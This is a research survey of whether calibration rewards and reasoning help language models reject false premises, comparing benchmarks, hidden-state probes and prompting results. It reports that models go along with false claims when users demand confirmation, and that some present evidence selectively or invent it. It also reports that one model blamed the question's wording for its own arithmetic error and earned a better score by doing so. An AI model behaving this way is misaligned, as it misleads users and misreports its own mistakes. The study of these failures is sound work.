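In case 3, the grader compares only the year, so "1921" is equally likely to be accepted whether the premise is true or false. The probability of the premise therefore doesn't affect the sum. Model B should state 0.9 even though it is nearly sure that there was no relativity prize, and the user can't infer anything about the premise from that confidence.

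In case 4, the two models can give different replies. For B, denying the premise has a 90% chance of being right and giving the year has a 9% chance, so B should deny it. But if the grader accepts a bare denial, A should deny it too, because its denial has a 10% chance of being right and its best guess at the year has only a 9% chance. A would then be disputing a premise to which it assigns a 90% probability. If the premise were true, this would be a false challenge, although the stated confidence of 0.10 would at least show the user that the denial is probably wrong. Denial would be a weaker strategy for A if the reply also had to state the correct fact, since A could get that wrong.

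### Why the training might still transfer

The best argument for transfer starts with case 2. Suppose a quarter of the training questions have false premises, as in Yu and colleagues' Reddit data, and the grader rejects every answer to them. The model answers 80% of the other questions correctly, so its overall accuracy is 60%. It could state its confidence in two ways:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Average Brier penalty | Average reward |
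|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 with a sound premise, 0 with a false one | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets 0.12 more reward because it can detect which questions have false premises. A proper scoring rule rewards any information that helps predict whether the grader will accept an answer, including whether the premise is true. A model that reported its true chance of success on every question in case 2 would have to detect the false premises, and would then have most of what it needs to correct the user.

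Ordinary training sets contain few such questions, so in case 1 the argument has to rely on habits the model learns elsewhere. RLCR gives the model practice at looking for reasons to doubt an answer. In the longer of their two prompts, used for HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues ask for specific uncertainties and give ambiguities in the question as an example. They suggest that this reasoning helps the calibration carry over to new subjects, and that the training is more robust because the model's confidence has to keep adjusting as its accuracy improves. A model with this practice might examine a question's premise without any training on false premises.

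The Jerlov Award example shows that a model's analysis of its own answer can extend to what the question assumes. The RLCR model's analysis included doubt about the name it had given and also the possibility that nobody received the award in 2018. This doubt about the question's premise was unfounded, since Annick Bricaud won that year.

### Why that may not be enough

Despite this doubt, the model named a winner. In RLCR's response format, the analysis comes after the answer, and the longer prompt includes the instruction "You should not suggest ways of fixing the response". A doubt that first appears in the analysis can therefore lower the confidence but cannot change the answer. To correct the user, the model would have to question the premise earlier, in the reasoning it writes before answering. Its confidence of 0.25 also doesn't show how much of the doubt was about the award and how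 much was about the name.

The model can also identify the wrong problem in its analysis. Damani and colleagues describe a puzzle about how many different films five friends watched. An RLCR model trained on mathematics answered 71 instead of 63 because it counted some films more than once. In its analysis, the model did not mention this mistake but called the question's wording ambiguous and gave a confidence of 0.6. Doubting the question helped its score because the answer was wrong, even though the fault was in its own arithmetic. A model could learn to express this sort of doubt without getting better at recognizing false premises.

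The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of questions either, because it establishes only which confidence earns the most reward on the questions scored in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists unfamiliar questions among the causes of error and gives the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A false-premise question can be deceptive in a similar way, because it looks like an ordinary request for a date or a name. Even without this difficulty, transfer to new questions is uneven. *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a penalty based on the Brier score with a reward for appropriate abstention, and its results on new question sets vary with both the training set and the test set.

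Training may also fail to produce the confidence that would earn the highest reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B-Instruct on TriviaQA with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little to tune these runs, so they show only that calibration was not easy to achieve in this setting. But if a model's confidence doesn't respond to its errors on the training questions, we have little reason to expect it to respond to false premises.

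Even a model that succeeded completely in case 2 would not correct the user's mistake. It could respond to every false-premise question with something like "1921, 0% confident" and earn the highest available reward. The user might then conclude that the prize for relativity came in some other year.

### Scoring the claim directly

A scoring rule can also apply directly to a presented claim. The model reads "Einstein received the Nobel Prize for relativity" and states the probability q that this is true. Its reward is

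−(q − 1[claim true])²

The outcome is now whether the claim is true, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. A q near 0 therefore means "false", as it does with P(True).

The incentives also differ. If the claim has probability p of being true, the best average reward is −p(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to −0.25 when p is one half, so a justified rejection gets the same reward as a justified acceptance, and near-zero confidence in a claim can be a complete success. Under RLCR, the best average reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p². This is lowest when p is 0, since near-zero confidence in an answer means that the model has failed to find a good one.

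Someone must extract the claim from a question before applying such a score, as Kim and colleagues do when they list and check a question's presuppositions. Wang and colleagues, in their work on misplaced corrections, do this with two prompts, and the second allows only "true" or "false" as a reply. The model then no longer has to notice a false claim while working out which year to give as the answer.

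The two rewards differ less when a user asks directly, "Did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize for relativity?" If the model answers "No" with a confidence of 0.95, its confidence in its answer is also its confidence that the claim is false. RLCR can train that judgement if its training set contains such questions.

But RLCR does not require the model's confidence in a claim and in its negation to add up to 1, because it scores each answer separately. A model that reached the best possible confidence on both questions would be consistent, because the true probabilities add up to 1. But a model may be inconsistent outside the training set, as Damani and colleagues found when they added up a model's confidence in competing answers. Scoring claims one at a time wouldn't guarantee consistency either, though training on each claim together with its negation would at least penalize inconsistency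 on those claims.

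## How is the rejection of false premises tested, and how well do models do?

A test for false premises, like a calibration reward, requires a rule for which replies count as correct. The main benchmarks use different rules, so a high score can mean that a model corrects its users' mistakes, or only that it often declines to answer.

The studies below tested models that companies and research groups had already released. None compared a calibration-trained model with an ordinary one, but their results give a baseline for judging any benefit from calibration training.

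### CREPE, FalseQA, (QA)² and SelfAware

CREPE uses questions that people asked on Reddit. One example, quoted in *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025), is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store electric current. For each question with a false presupposition, the dataset supplies the presupposition and a correction, so a system can succeed or fail at several separate steps. Yu and colleagues found that their systems were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposes but struggled to predict whether that presupposition was true, mainly because they had trouble finding relevant passages in a large collection of text. Those systems date from 2022, and their failures are better evidence of how hard it is to search for relevant text than of how a current chat model would perform.

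FalseQA (2023) has questions that are much easier for people, such as "What is the most common color of human's wings?" Shafiei and colleagues report that earlier language models struggled with such questions but recent ones handle them easily, so a good score on FalseQA is now only weak evidence that a model can reject false premises.

(QA)², also from 2023, contains questions with "questionable assumptions", which may be false or just impossible to verify. For example, someone who asks "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" assumes that Hulu will get the season. Shafiei and colleagues object that such an assumption can become true later, which would make the answer key wrong.

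SelfAware mixes questions that have known answers with questions that don't. It detects abstentions automatically by measuring how similar a reply is in meaning to other sentences. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *AbstentionBench* that this method misses many of the ways a model can properly decline to answer. They also left SelfAware out of their benchmark because its unanswerable questions aren't labeled with the reason they can't be answered. A SelfAware score therefore can't show whether a model noticed a false premise or recognized that nobody knows the answer.

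They expected SelfAware to give similar results to Known Unknown Questions, a dataset that does have such labels. One of its items asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics. A model can answer well by saying that nobody has chosen the host yet, and it doesn't need to correct the user.

### What counts as success in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. It covers six reasons not to give a direct answer: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the question is subjective, the context lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intention is unclear. The false-premise questions come from FalseQA, (QA)² and parts of two other datasets.

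A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. Its instructions include the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and give "Leopards don't have wings" as a good reply. Replies such as "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" are also acceptable under these instructions, so correcting the premise and abstaining get the same score.

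The judge's instructions also count expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions. The reply "Probably 1921, but I'm only 40% sure" might therefore pass, even though it accepts the false premise about Einstein. This would be a serious problem in a test of calibration training, because a model that learned to express low confidence in its answers could score higher on AbstentionBench without detecting any more false premises. The judge also makes mistakes, and its labels differed from those of human annotators on about 12% of a sample of replies.

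The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also served as the judge, had a recall of 0.53 on false premises, the lowest of its six scores. Its recall was 0.79 on questions with unknown answers and 0.95 on questions about recent events. Even though bare refusals counted as successes, it gave an ordinary answer to nearly half of the false-premise questions.

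### MultiHoax and the two meanings of "I do not know"

MultiHoax separates two reasons for declining that AbstentionBench combines. Shafiei and colleagues wrote 700 questions about seven countries and ten subjects, each with a false premise. Claude 3.5 Haiku extracted facts from Wikipedia and drafted questions, and a reviewer selected and edited them. Second reviewers then checked the questions against Wikipedia. They confirmed a false premise in 576, found none in 67 and could not decide about 57, so the team revised the doubtful ones.

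Each question takes at least two steps to answer. For example, one question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's 125 kg freestyle event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. The first step is to identify these as the 2016 Games in Rio, and the second is to recognize that no Iranian won the 125 kg event there. Hassan Yazdani, one of the three wrestlers offered as answers, did win a freestyle gold medal in Rio, but at 74 kg. A model that only connects Iran, wrestling and Rio will probably choose him.

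The fourth option, "I do not know", is the only acceptable choice. But a well-calibrated model with no information about Zahra Nemati should also choose it, so the choice alone doesn't show that a model detected the false premise. Shafiei and colleagues therefore ask a model that chooses "I do not know" for its reason. It can reply that it was uncertain and lacked the knowledge, or that the question contained false information. Only the second reason counts as detection.

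The same reply can therefore get different marks in different studies. The table applies the published criteria to replies to the question "In which year did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize for relativity?" It includes the three categories that Sieker and colleagues used in their study of political presuppositions.

| Reply | AbstentionBench | MultiHoax | Sieker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
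| "1921" | failure | failure | accommodated |
| "I don't know" | success | success only if the model then says that the question was false | probably imprecise |
| "Probably 1921, but I'm only 40% sure" | possibly success | failure, since the model has chosen a year | accommodated |
| "He never won it for relativity" | success | success, through "I do not know" and the right reason | rejected |

Shafiei and colleagues collected their results in February 2025, so the scores describe models that are now old.

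| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Score for giving the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A model that picked options at random would choose "I do not know" 25% of the time, so four of the six models did worse than chance, evidently because the wrong answers were plausible. Claude's lead may be partly due to how the questions were written, because a model from the same family wrote the first drafts.

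The scores in the last column are harder to interpret, because the paper does not state what they are a share of. If they were a share of all 700 questions, they could not be higher than the scores in the first column, but for GPT-4o and DeepSeek they are. If they are a share of the "I do not know" replies, GPT-4o recognized the false premise in about 6% of all questions (0.23 × 0.25) and Claude in about 11%. On either reading, no model recognized it in much more than a quarter of the questions. At least half of Claude's "I do not know" replies did not come with the right reason, though a test that stopped after the first step would have counted them all as correct.

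The follow-up question may overstate the models' ability, since it mentions the possibility of false information and could prompt a model to flag a problem it had missed. To check whether the multiple-choice format mattered, Shafiei and colleagues also had four models write their own answers with a short explanation. Claude again scored 0.46, while GPT-4o scored 0.20, Gemini 0.18 and Qwen 0.22. The models still missed most of the false premises without a list of wrong answers to choose from.

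### Why tests need true premises as well

Every premise in MultiHoax is false, so its scores can't show how often a model disputes true premises. Suppose a test has 100 questions with false premises and 100 with true ones. Models A and B both dispute 80 of the false premises, but A disputes 5 of the true ones and B disputes 60. A test with only false premises would give both models the same score of 80%. With the true premises included, precision, the share of a model's objections that are justified, is 80/85 = 0.94 for A and 80/140 = 0.57 for B.

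AbstentionBench includes questions that models should answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so excessive abstention was rare. This is some evidence that models don't object indiscriminately, but how strong it is depends on how closely the answerable questions resemble the ones they should abstain on. A model that never disputes ordinary trivia might still dispute the true premise that Einstein gave his Nobel lecture on relativity.

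Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, use both kinds of claim throughout. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed. They then put each claim into five requests that take it for granted to different degrees. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the requests are roughly as follows:

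- a neutral request to verify whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile
- a remark that the user has heard this, with a request to hear more
- a statement that people widely accept it, with a request for further evidence
- a request for help in writing an article that confirms it, citing "credible sources"
- a demand for a comprehensive report confirming it

A language model then judges whether each reply agrees with the claim, disagrees with it or stays neutral. A reply counts as accurate if it agrees with a true claim, disagrees with a false one or stays neutral on a mixed one. Replying "I don't know" to a false claim therefore does not count as accurate. The judge's labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400 replies, though the judge was least reliable at recognizing neutral ones.

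### Plausible falsehoods in political questions

Sieker and colleagues studied premises that they thought any informed person would reject. They wrote 1,104 prompts in German, each falsely presupposing that a leading politician had been active at another party's conference. One asks whether the audience didn't applaud after Lars Klingbeil, of the centre-left SPD, gave a speech at the conference of the centre-right CDU. They gave each model every prompt three times and classified the replies by hand.

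| Model | Rejected the premise | Imprecise | Accommodated the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.08% | 5.96% | 9.96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.55% | 34.42% | 50.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.44% | 6.05% | 91.51% |

The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50.05%, but its table gives 15.55%, and only the table's figure adds up to 100% with the other two categories. All three models are now old. One of the two small models accepted most of the falsehoods and the other accepted half. Llama gave many other users imprecise replies that did not correct them.

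GPT-4o's high rejection rate depended strongly on how implausible the premise was. Half the prompts described likely conference activities, such as speeches, and half described unlikely ones, such as karaoke. GPT-4o rejected 94.33% of the unlikely premises but only 73.72% of the likely ones. It also rejected 91.42% of premises that placed politicians from the left-wing Die Linke at the right-wing AfD's conference or the reverse, compared with 69.66% when the parties were Die Linke and the SPD.

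In its reply about Klingbeil, GPT-4o denied that he had given the speech and added that leading politicians rarely speak at a rival party's conference. This is a reasonable argument from plausibility, but it requires no knowledge of the conference. The same argument would lead a model to dispute a true report of a guest speech. Since all the premises in this experiment were false, the results can't show how often GPT-4o would make that mistake.

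Wording had less consistent effects. Llama rejected 20.51% of premises in plain questions but only 9.36% when the question contained a word such as "possibly". GPT-4o's rates were 84.50% and 82.79%, too close to indicate a real difference.

These results also suggest a limit to how well any easy test predicts ordinary use. People usually hold false beliefs because the beliefs are plausible. For example, it is plausible that Einstein won his Nobel Prize for relativity, because he is famous for relativity and did win the prize. A model that rejects claims about winged humans and karaoke at party conferences might still accept that one.

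### What reasoning training does

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and developers often train such models with rewards for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary models from which they were made. Average recall across AbstentionBench fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. The paper's headline figure, a 24% decline, matches the average of these two falls in percentage points.

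They also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose makers released a version after each stage of training, which let them isolate the effect of RLVR, the right-or-wrong reward. RLVR reduced average recall from 0.53 to 0.51 in the 8B model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70B model. These drops fit the argument that RLVR encourages guessing, but they are small.

False premises are only one of the reasons not to answer that these averages cover. Some of the clearest failures were on mathematics problems with necessary information removed, where the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise sets, (QA)² and part of a dataset called CoCoNot, although its average over the whole benchmark was slightly lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the two models for anyone to attribute this difference to reasoning.

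Sathyanathan and colleagues tested newer models in December 2025 and January 2026, with reasoning switched on and off or set to different levels. Developers have since released others, so these scores also describe an earlier generation. The table shows the percentage of accurate replies for four of the six models they tested. The columns for all true and all false claims average over the five kinds of request.

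| Model | Reasoning | All true claims | All false claims | False claims, neutral question | False claims, demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | minimal | 74.3 | 63.3 | 79.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | medium | 74.1 | 68.3 | 79.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | off | 87.2 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 86.2 | 73.7 | 84.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | off | 76.8 | 54.7 | 74.7 | 36.5 |
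| Qwen 3 8B | on | 69.8 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | off | 64.2 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | medium | 75.1 | 58.1 | 78.8 | 29.6 |

Reasoning made all six models better at handling false claims, but they still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of them. The true claims matter because a model can also improve on false claims by becoming more reluctant to agree with any claim. This explains much of Qwen 3 8B's gain. Reasoning raised its accuracy on false claims by 12.5 points but lowered its accuracy on true claims by 7 points, so the average of the two rose by less than 3 points. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.1 points on false claims and lost only 1 point on true ones.

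These results seem to conflict with AbstentionBench because the two studies reward different behaviour. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more decisive, with fewer neutral replies. This helps when a claim is definitely false and the model should disagree, but hurts when it should withhold judgement. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on mixed claims, for example, fell from 25.7% without reasoning to 7.9% with it. Training can therefore make a model reject more falsehoods while making it abstain less often, so an increase in abstention after calibration training would not show that the model had become better at rejecting false claims.

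The last two columns help distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning rejected 84.0% of the false claims when the user asked neutrally whether they were true, but only 58.8% when the user demanded a report confirming them. So for at least a quarter of the false claims, the model rejected the claim when asked whether it was true but did not challenge it when the request assumed it. Part of this may be obedience, since a model can follow a request to write in favour of a claim without treating it as true. But accuracy was already lower with milder requests. For example, the model disagreed with 76.4% of the false claims when the user said that people widely accepted them and asked for further evidence.

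True claims showed the reverse pattern, with Gemini's accuracy rising from 80.3% for the neutral question to 91.4% for the demand. The stronger requests made Gemini more likely to agree whether or not the claim was true, and its accuracy fell more on false claims than it rose on true ones.

Instructions can get models to object to some false premises they would otherwise accept. Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt that told models to question the user about nonsensical requests or incorrect assumptions, and to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision, so the models must already have been able to produce some of these replies. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt would fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

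Models also express doubts in their written reasoning that do not affect the reply. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning but still supported the claim. In most of those cases, it introduced small errors as it gathered supporting evidence, and later steps built on the errors until the conclusion looked well founded. In 43% of the 240 cases, the model presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it invented evidence.

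Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. If models register doubt about false premises in the same way, their confidence might reflect some of that doubt even when they answer as though the premise were true.

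## Does a model's confidence drop when a question contains a false premise?

In detailed tests, Wagner found that a model's confidence in its answers barely changes when real users' questions rest on false premises. It does drop in some special cases, such as questions about countries that don't exist. If it dropped for false premises in general, software could use one confidence threshold to catch them along with ordinary mistakes.

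### Confidence and hidden states on SelfAware

The study covers five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. None was trained with calibration rewards, so the results show what confidence lacks without such training but don't test whether the training would help.

Wagner gave each model up to 300 questions from SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. He sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

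For each question, he recorded the model's output confidence and its hidden state. Output confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. The hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model just before it starts to write. He then trained the same simple kind of classifier on each, because comparing raw confidence with a classifier trained on hidden states would put confidence at a disadvantage. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

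| Information | Right answers against wrong ones | Answerable questions against unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence was fairly good at identifying wrong answers but little better than chance at identifying unanswerable questions. The averages for Gemma 2 2B show why. On a scale where 0 is the model's average confidence, its confidence averaged 0.77 on questions it got right, −0.23 on questions it got wrong and −0.05 on unanswerable ones. It was less confident on unanswerable questions than on those it got right, but no less confident than on those it got wrong, so a low score could mean either that the question had no answer or that the model didn't know it.

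These averages also suggest that the models' low accuracy partly explains the poor AUROC. Gemma got 28% of the answerable questions right, so its average confidence on all of them was about 0.28 × 0.77 − 0.72 × 0.23 = 0.05, barely above the −0.05 for unanswerable ones. A model that got most of the answerable questions right would probably show a larger gap, but the five models' accuracies are too similar to test this.

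The hidden state did much better, but SelfAware makes the task easy. Its unanswerable questions include philosophical and subjective ones, which use different words from questions about facts. Wagner trained another classifier on only the words in each question, without a language model, and its AUROC was 0.87. Most of the hidden state's apparent success could therefore come from recognizing a type of wording.

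He also checked whether the result came from the labels. They put correctly and wrongly answered questions in one group, so the classifier might have learned to ignore the difference. When he left the wrongly answered questions out of training, the classifier still grouped them with the correctly answered ones and separated them from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

Using both confidence and answerability to decide when to abstain preserved more correct answers than using confidence alone. Wagner set limits on how often a model could answer an unanswerable question (15%) or give a wrong answer to an answerable one (50%). For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on confidence alone met both limits but kept only 5 of the 16 correct answers in the test set. Separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 12. A single score combining the two kept 13, so separate thresholds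 are not essential. With only 16 correct answers, these differences are rough estimates.

### False premises in real users' questions

CREPE is a better test because its questions with sound and false premises come from the same Reddit forum. Wording alone distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of only 0.59. Wagner used 500 questions of each kind to compare several ways of detecting false premises.

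| Signal | What it measures | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | the probabilities of the text in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Trained confidence classifier | the same information, after training | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK) | whether the model says it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | whether the model judges its own answer true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Premise check | whether the model says the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
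| Wording | the words in the question, with no language model | 0.59 |
| Trained hidden-state classifier | the model's internal representation of the question | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of averages | how far the hidden state lies towards the false-premise average | 0.74–0.78 |

Raw confidence was at or close to chance. Models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as questions with sound ones.

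The P(True) result is especially relevant to calibration rewards because both involve a model judging its own answer. P(True) was only slightly better than chance for every model and slightly worse than the classifier that read only the words. The comparison with calibration rewards isn't exact, because P(True) comes from a separate question asked after the answer, and these models weren't trained to make it accurate.

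Asking models about the premise directly helped less than one might expect. When asked whether a question was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 93% for sound questions and 84% for questions with false premises. The smallest Qwen model approved nearly every question and scored 0.43, which is below chance. On SelfAware, P(IK) had scored 0.88 for one model and 0.81 for another, so success at recognizing unanswerable questions did not carry over to false premises.

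The hidden state had the most information about the premise, though much less than on SelfAware. A classifier trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, which suggests that part of what it learned applies to both datasets. At an AUROC of about 0.7, though, rejecting most false-premise questions means rejecting many sound ones too. Wagner chose cutoffs intended to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. On new questions, the cutoffs let through 7% to 9% of those with false premises, but only 9% to 27% of the sound ones.

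Some of the errors may come from the test, since annotators don't always agree on which questions have false presuppositions. The models also had to reply in a few words, although people on the forum had asked for explanations. Longer answers might give the models more chance to notice a false presupposition.

A calibration reward could in principle teach a model to use the information in its hidden state when it states its confidence, but only if using that information earns a higher reward under the training questions and grading.

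### When a model states its confidence in words

Wagner did not ask models for a numerical confidence, the form of confidence that RLCR trains. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) did in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, which tested the small Apple model that app developers can run on users' devices. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, whether or not it was right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

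They also gave the model 110 questions with false premises, some of them about things that don't exist. It declined to answer or challenged the premise in 31% of cases, but refused only 0.7% of 150 questions with sound premises, so it did treat some false-premise questions differently. It answered the other 69% of the false-premise questions with a stated confidence of at least 80%, so users could not have told from its confidence that anything was wrong.

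Pandey and colleagues compared it with three other small models.

| Model | AUROC for its own right and wrong answers | Confident answers to false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 0.47 | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.47 | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 0.50 | 7.3% |

Stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones for any of these models, but the models differed widely in how often they confidently answered questions with false premises. Ministral did so a tenth as often as Apple's model, though its confidence was not a meaningfully better guide to whether its own answers were right. The comparison is imperfect because the last column leaves out any answer that accepted the premise with less than 80% confidence. Still, it suggests that a model can handle false premises fairly well even when its confidence in its own answers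 is not useful.

An experiment in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) may help explain why stated confidence is so insensitive to false premises. When a model wrongly said that Henry Feilden was an architect, the researchers replaced its answer before asking how confident it was. Substituting the correct answer, "politician", lowered its confidence about as much as substituting "priest" or "board game". The paper concludes that stated confidence depends on which answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is true. If so, a model that has committed to "1921" might remain confident in the year even if it could have worked out that the prize was not for relativity.

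### Why invented countries are different

Confidence sometimes drops when a question contains a false premise. Wagner gave Gemma 2 2B factual questions about invented countries and matching questions about well-known real ones. Output confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.90. He suggests that the model becomes less confident when it recognizes a name as fictional. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that confidence can reflect a false premise when the premise leaves the model without an obvious answer.

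The Einstein question is different because it has an obvious answer, "1921". The model has presumably seen Einstein, the Nobel Prize and that year together many times, and the false detail about relativity doesn't weaken that association. Confidence may depend more on how easily the model finds an answer than on whether the question makes sense.

A lack of knowledge doesn't always lower confidence either. In another of Wagner's tests, on capital cities, the unfamiliar cases were real countries that Gemma didn't know reliably, such as Nauru and the Comoros. Output uncertainty identified them with an AUROC of only 0.55, compared with 0.98 for internal features.

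Asking the same question repeatedly may help when a model has no settled answer. Pandey and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and made the system abstain when they disagreed. This reduced the Apple model's confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%. Among the questions it still answered, accuracy rose from 43% to 83%. This approach needs no access to the model's hidden state, but the extra samples take time.

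Sampling is likely to work less well for popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It used five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, because models tend to repeat these misconceptions confidently. The study tested false answers rather than false premises, but the same problem could arise with the relativity prize, since a model that answers "1921" all five times would pass a consistency check.

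### Telling a model to check premises

Models have some internal information about false premises, so an instruction might get them to use it. Wagner tested this on 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE by telling the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. An automatic check counted a reply as a challenge only if it explicitly denied the premise.

With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B never challenged a false premise. With the new instruction, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but it also challenged 57% of the sound ones. For example, it objected to one question by claiming that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although it is. Qwen2.5-7B challenged sound premises slightly more often than false ones.

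The instruction had made the models more likely to object but no better at identifying when they should. Wagner therefore used the hidden-state classifier to choose which questions should get the instruction. None of these questions were in the classifier's training data. For comparison, he also gave the instruction to the same share of questions, chosen at random.

| Which questions got the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises challenged | Llama-3.1-8B: sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound premises challenged |
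|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% with the most doubtful hidden-state scores | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The classifier caught more false premises than random selection and caused fewer false challenges. Wagner says it roughly tripled "challenge precision". By the usual definition, however, Llama's precision rose from 74/(74 + 57) = 56% to 42/(42 + 14) = 75%, and Qwen's rose from 49% to 72%. These are clear improvements, but the models now missed more than half of the false premises.

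Precision would also be lower on the forum itself, where only about a quarter of questions have false premises. If Llama's rates stayed the same, 30% of its objections there would be correct with the instruction on every question, and 50% with the classifier.

Even when a model rightly objects to a false premise, its correction can be wrong. Only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched CREPE's corrections in an automatic comparison. More of them may have been correct, since the comparison can miss a correct explanation that is worded differently. But some corrections were clearly wrong and could give the user a new false belief.

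### Do models know what they fail to say?

Researchers have two main ways to show that a model has information it does not use in a reply. They can look for the information in its hidden state, or ask a more direct question and see whether it answers correctly. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), which introduced FalseQA, makes an early claim of the second kind, stating that models have the information that the sun has no eyes, yet fail when asked how many eyes it has.

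*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested how well three older models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, identified questions that an accompanying passage didn't answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 6% to 46% across three datasets. A simple classifier that read the models' hidden state at the first word of the answer scored between 76% and 90%.

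The models could use much of this information when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. Their own scores then rose to between 54% and 92%, although they did somewhat worse on the answerable questions. When Slobodkin and colleagues removed the relevant part of one model's hidden state, its score fell from 50% to 31%. So the information was affecting the model's behaviour, even when it wasn't strong enough to stop the model from answering.

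Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a simpler signal in two newer models. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. A question's position along the resulting direction indicates whether the passage contains the answer. Strongly pushing the hidden state in this direction made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones, so the direction controls how willing a model is to answer.

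The signal carried over only partly to false premises. After the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each new dataset, the signal scored 71% to 79% on SelfAware but only 59% to 62% on CREPE. Random guessing scores about 50% when the two kinds of question are equally common. The models seem to represent a missing fact in a passage differently from a false assumption in a question, even though both call for something other than a direct answer.

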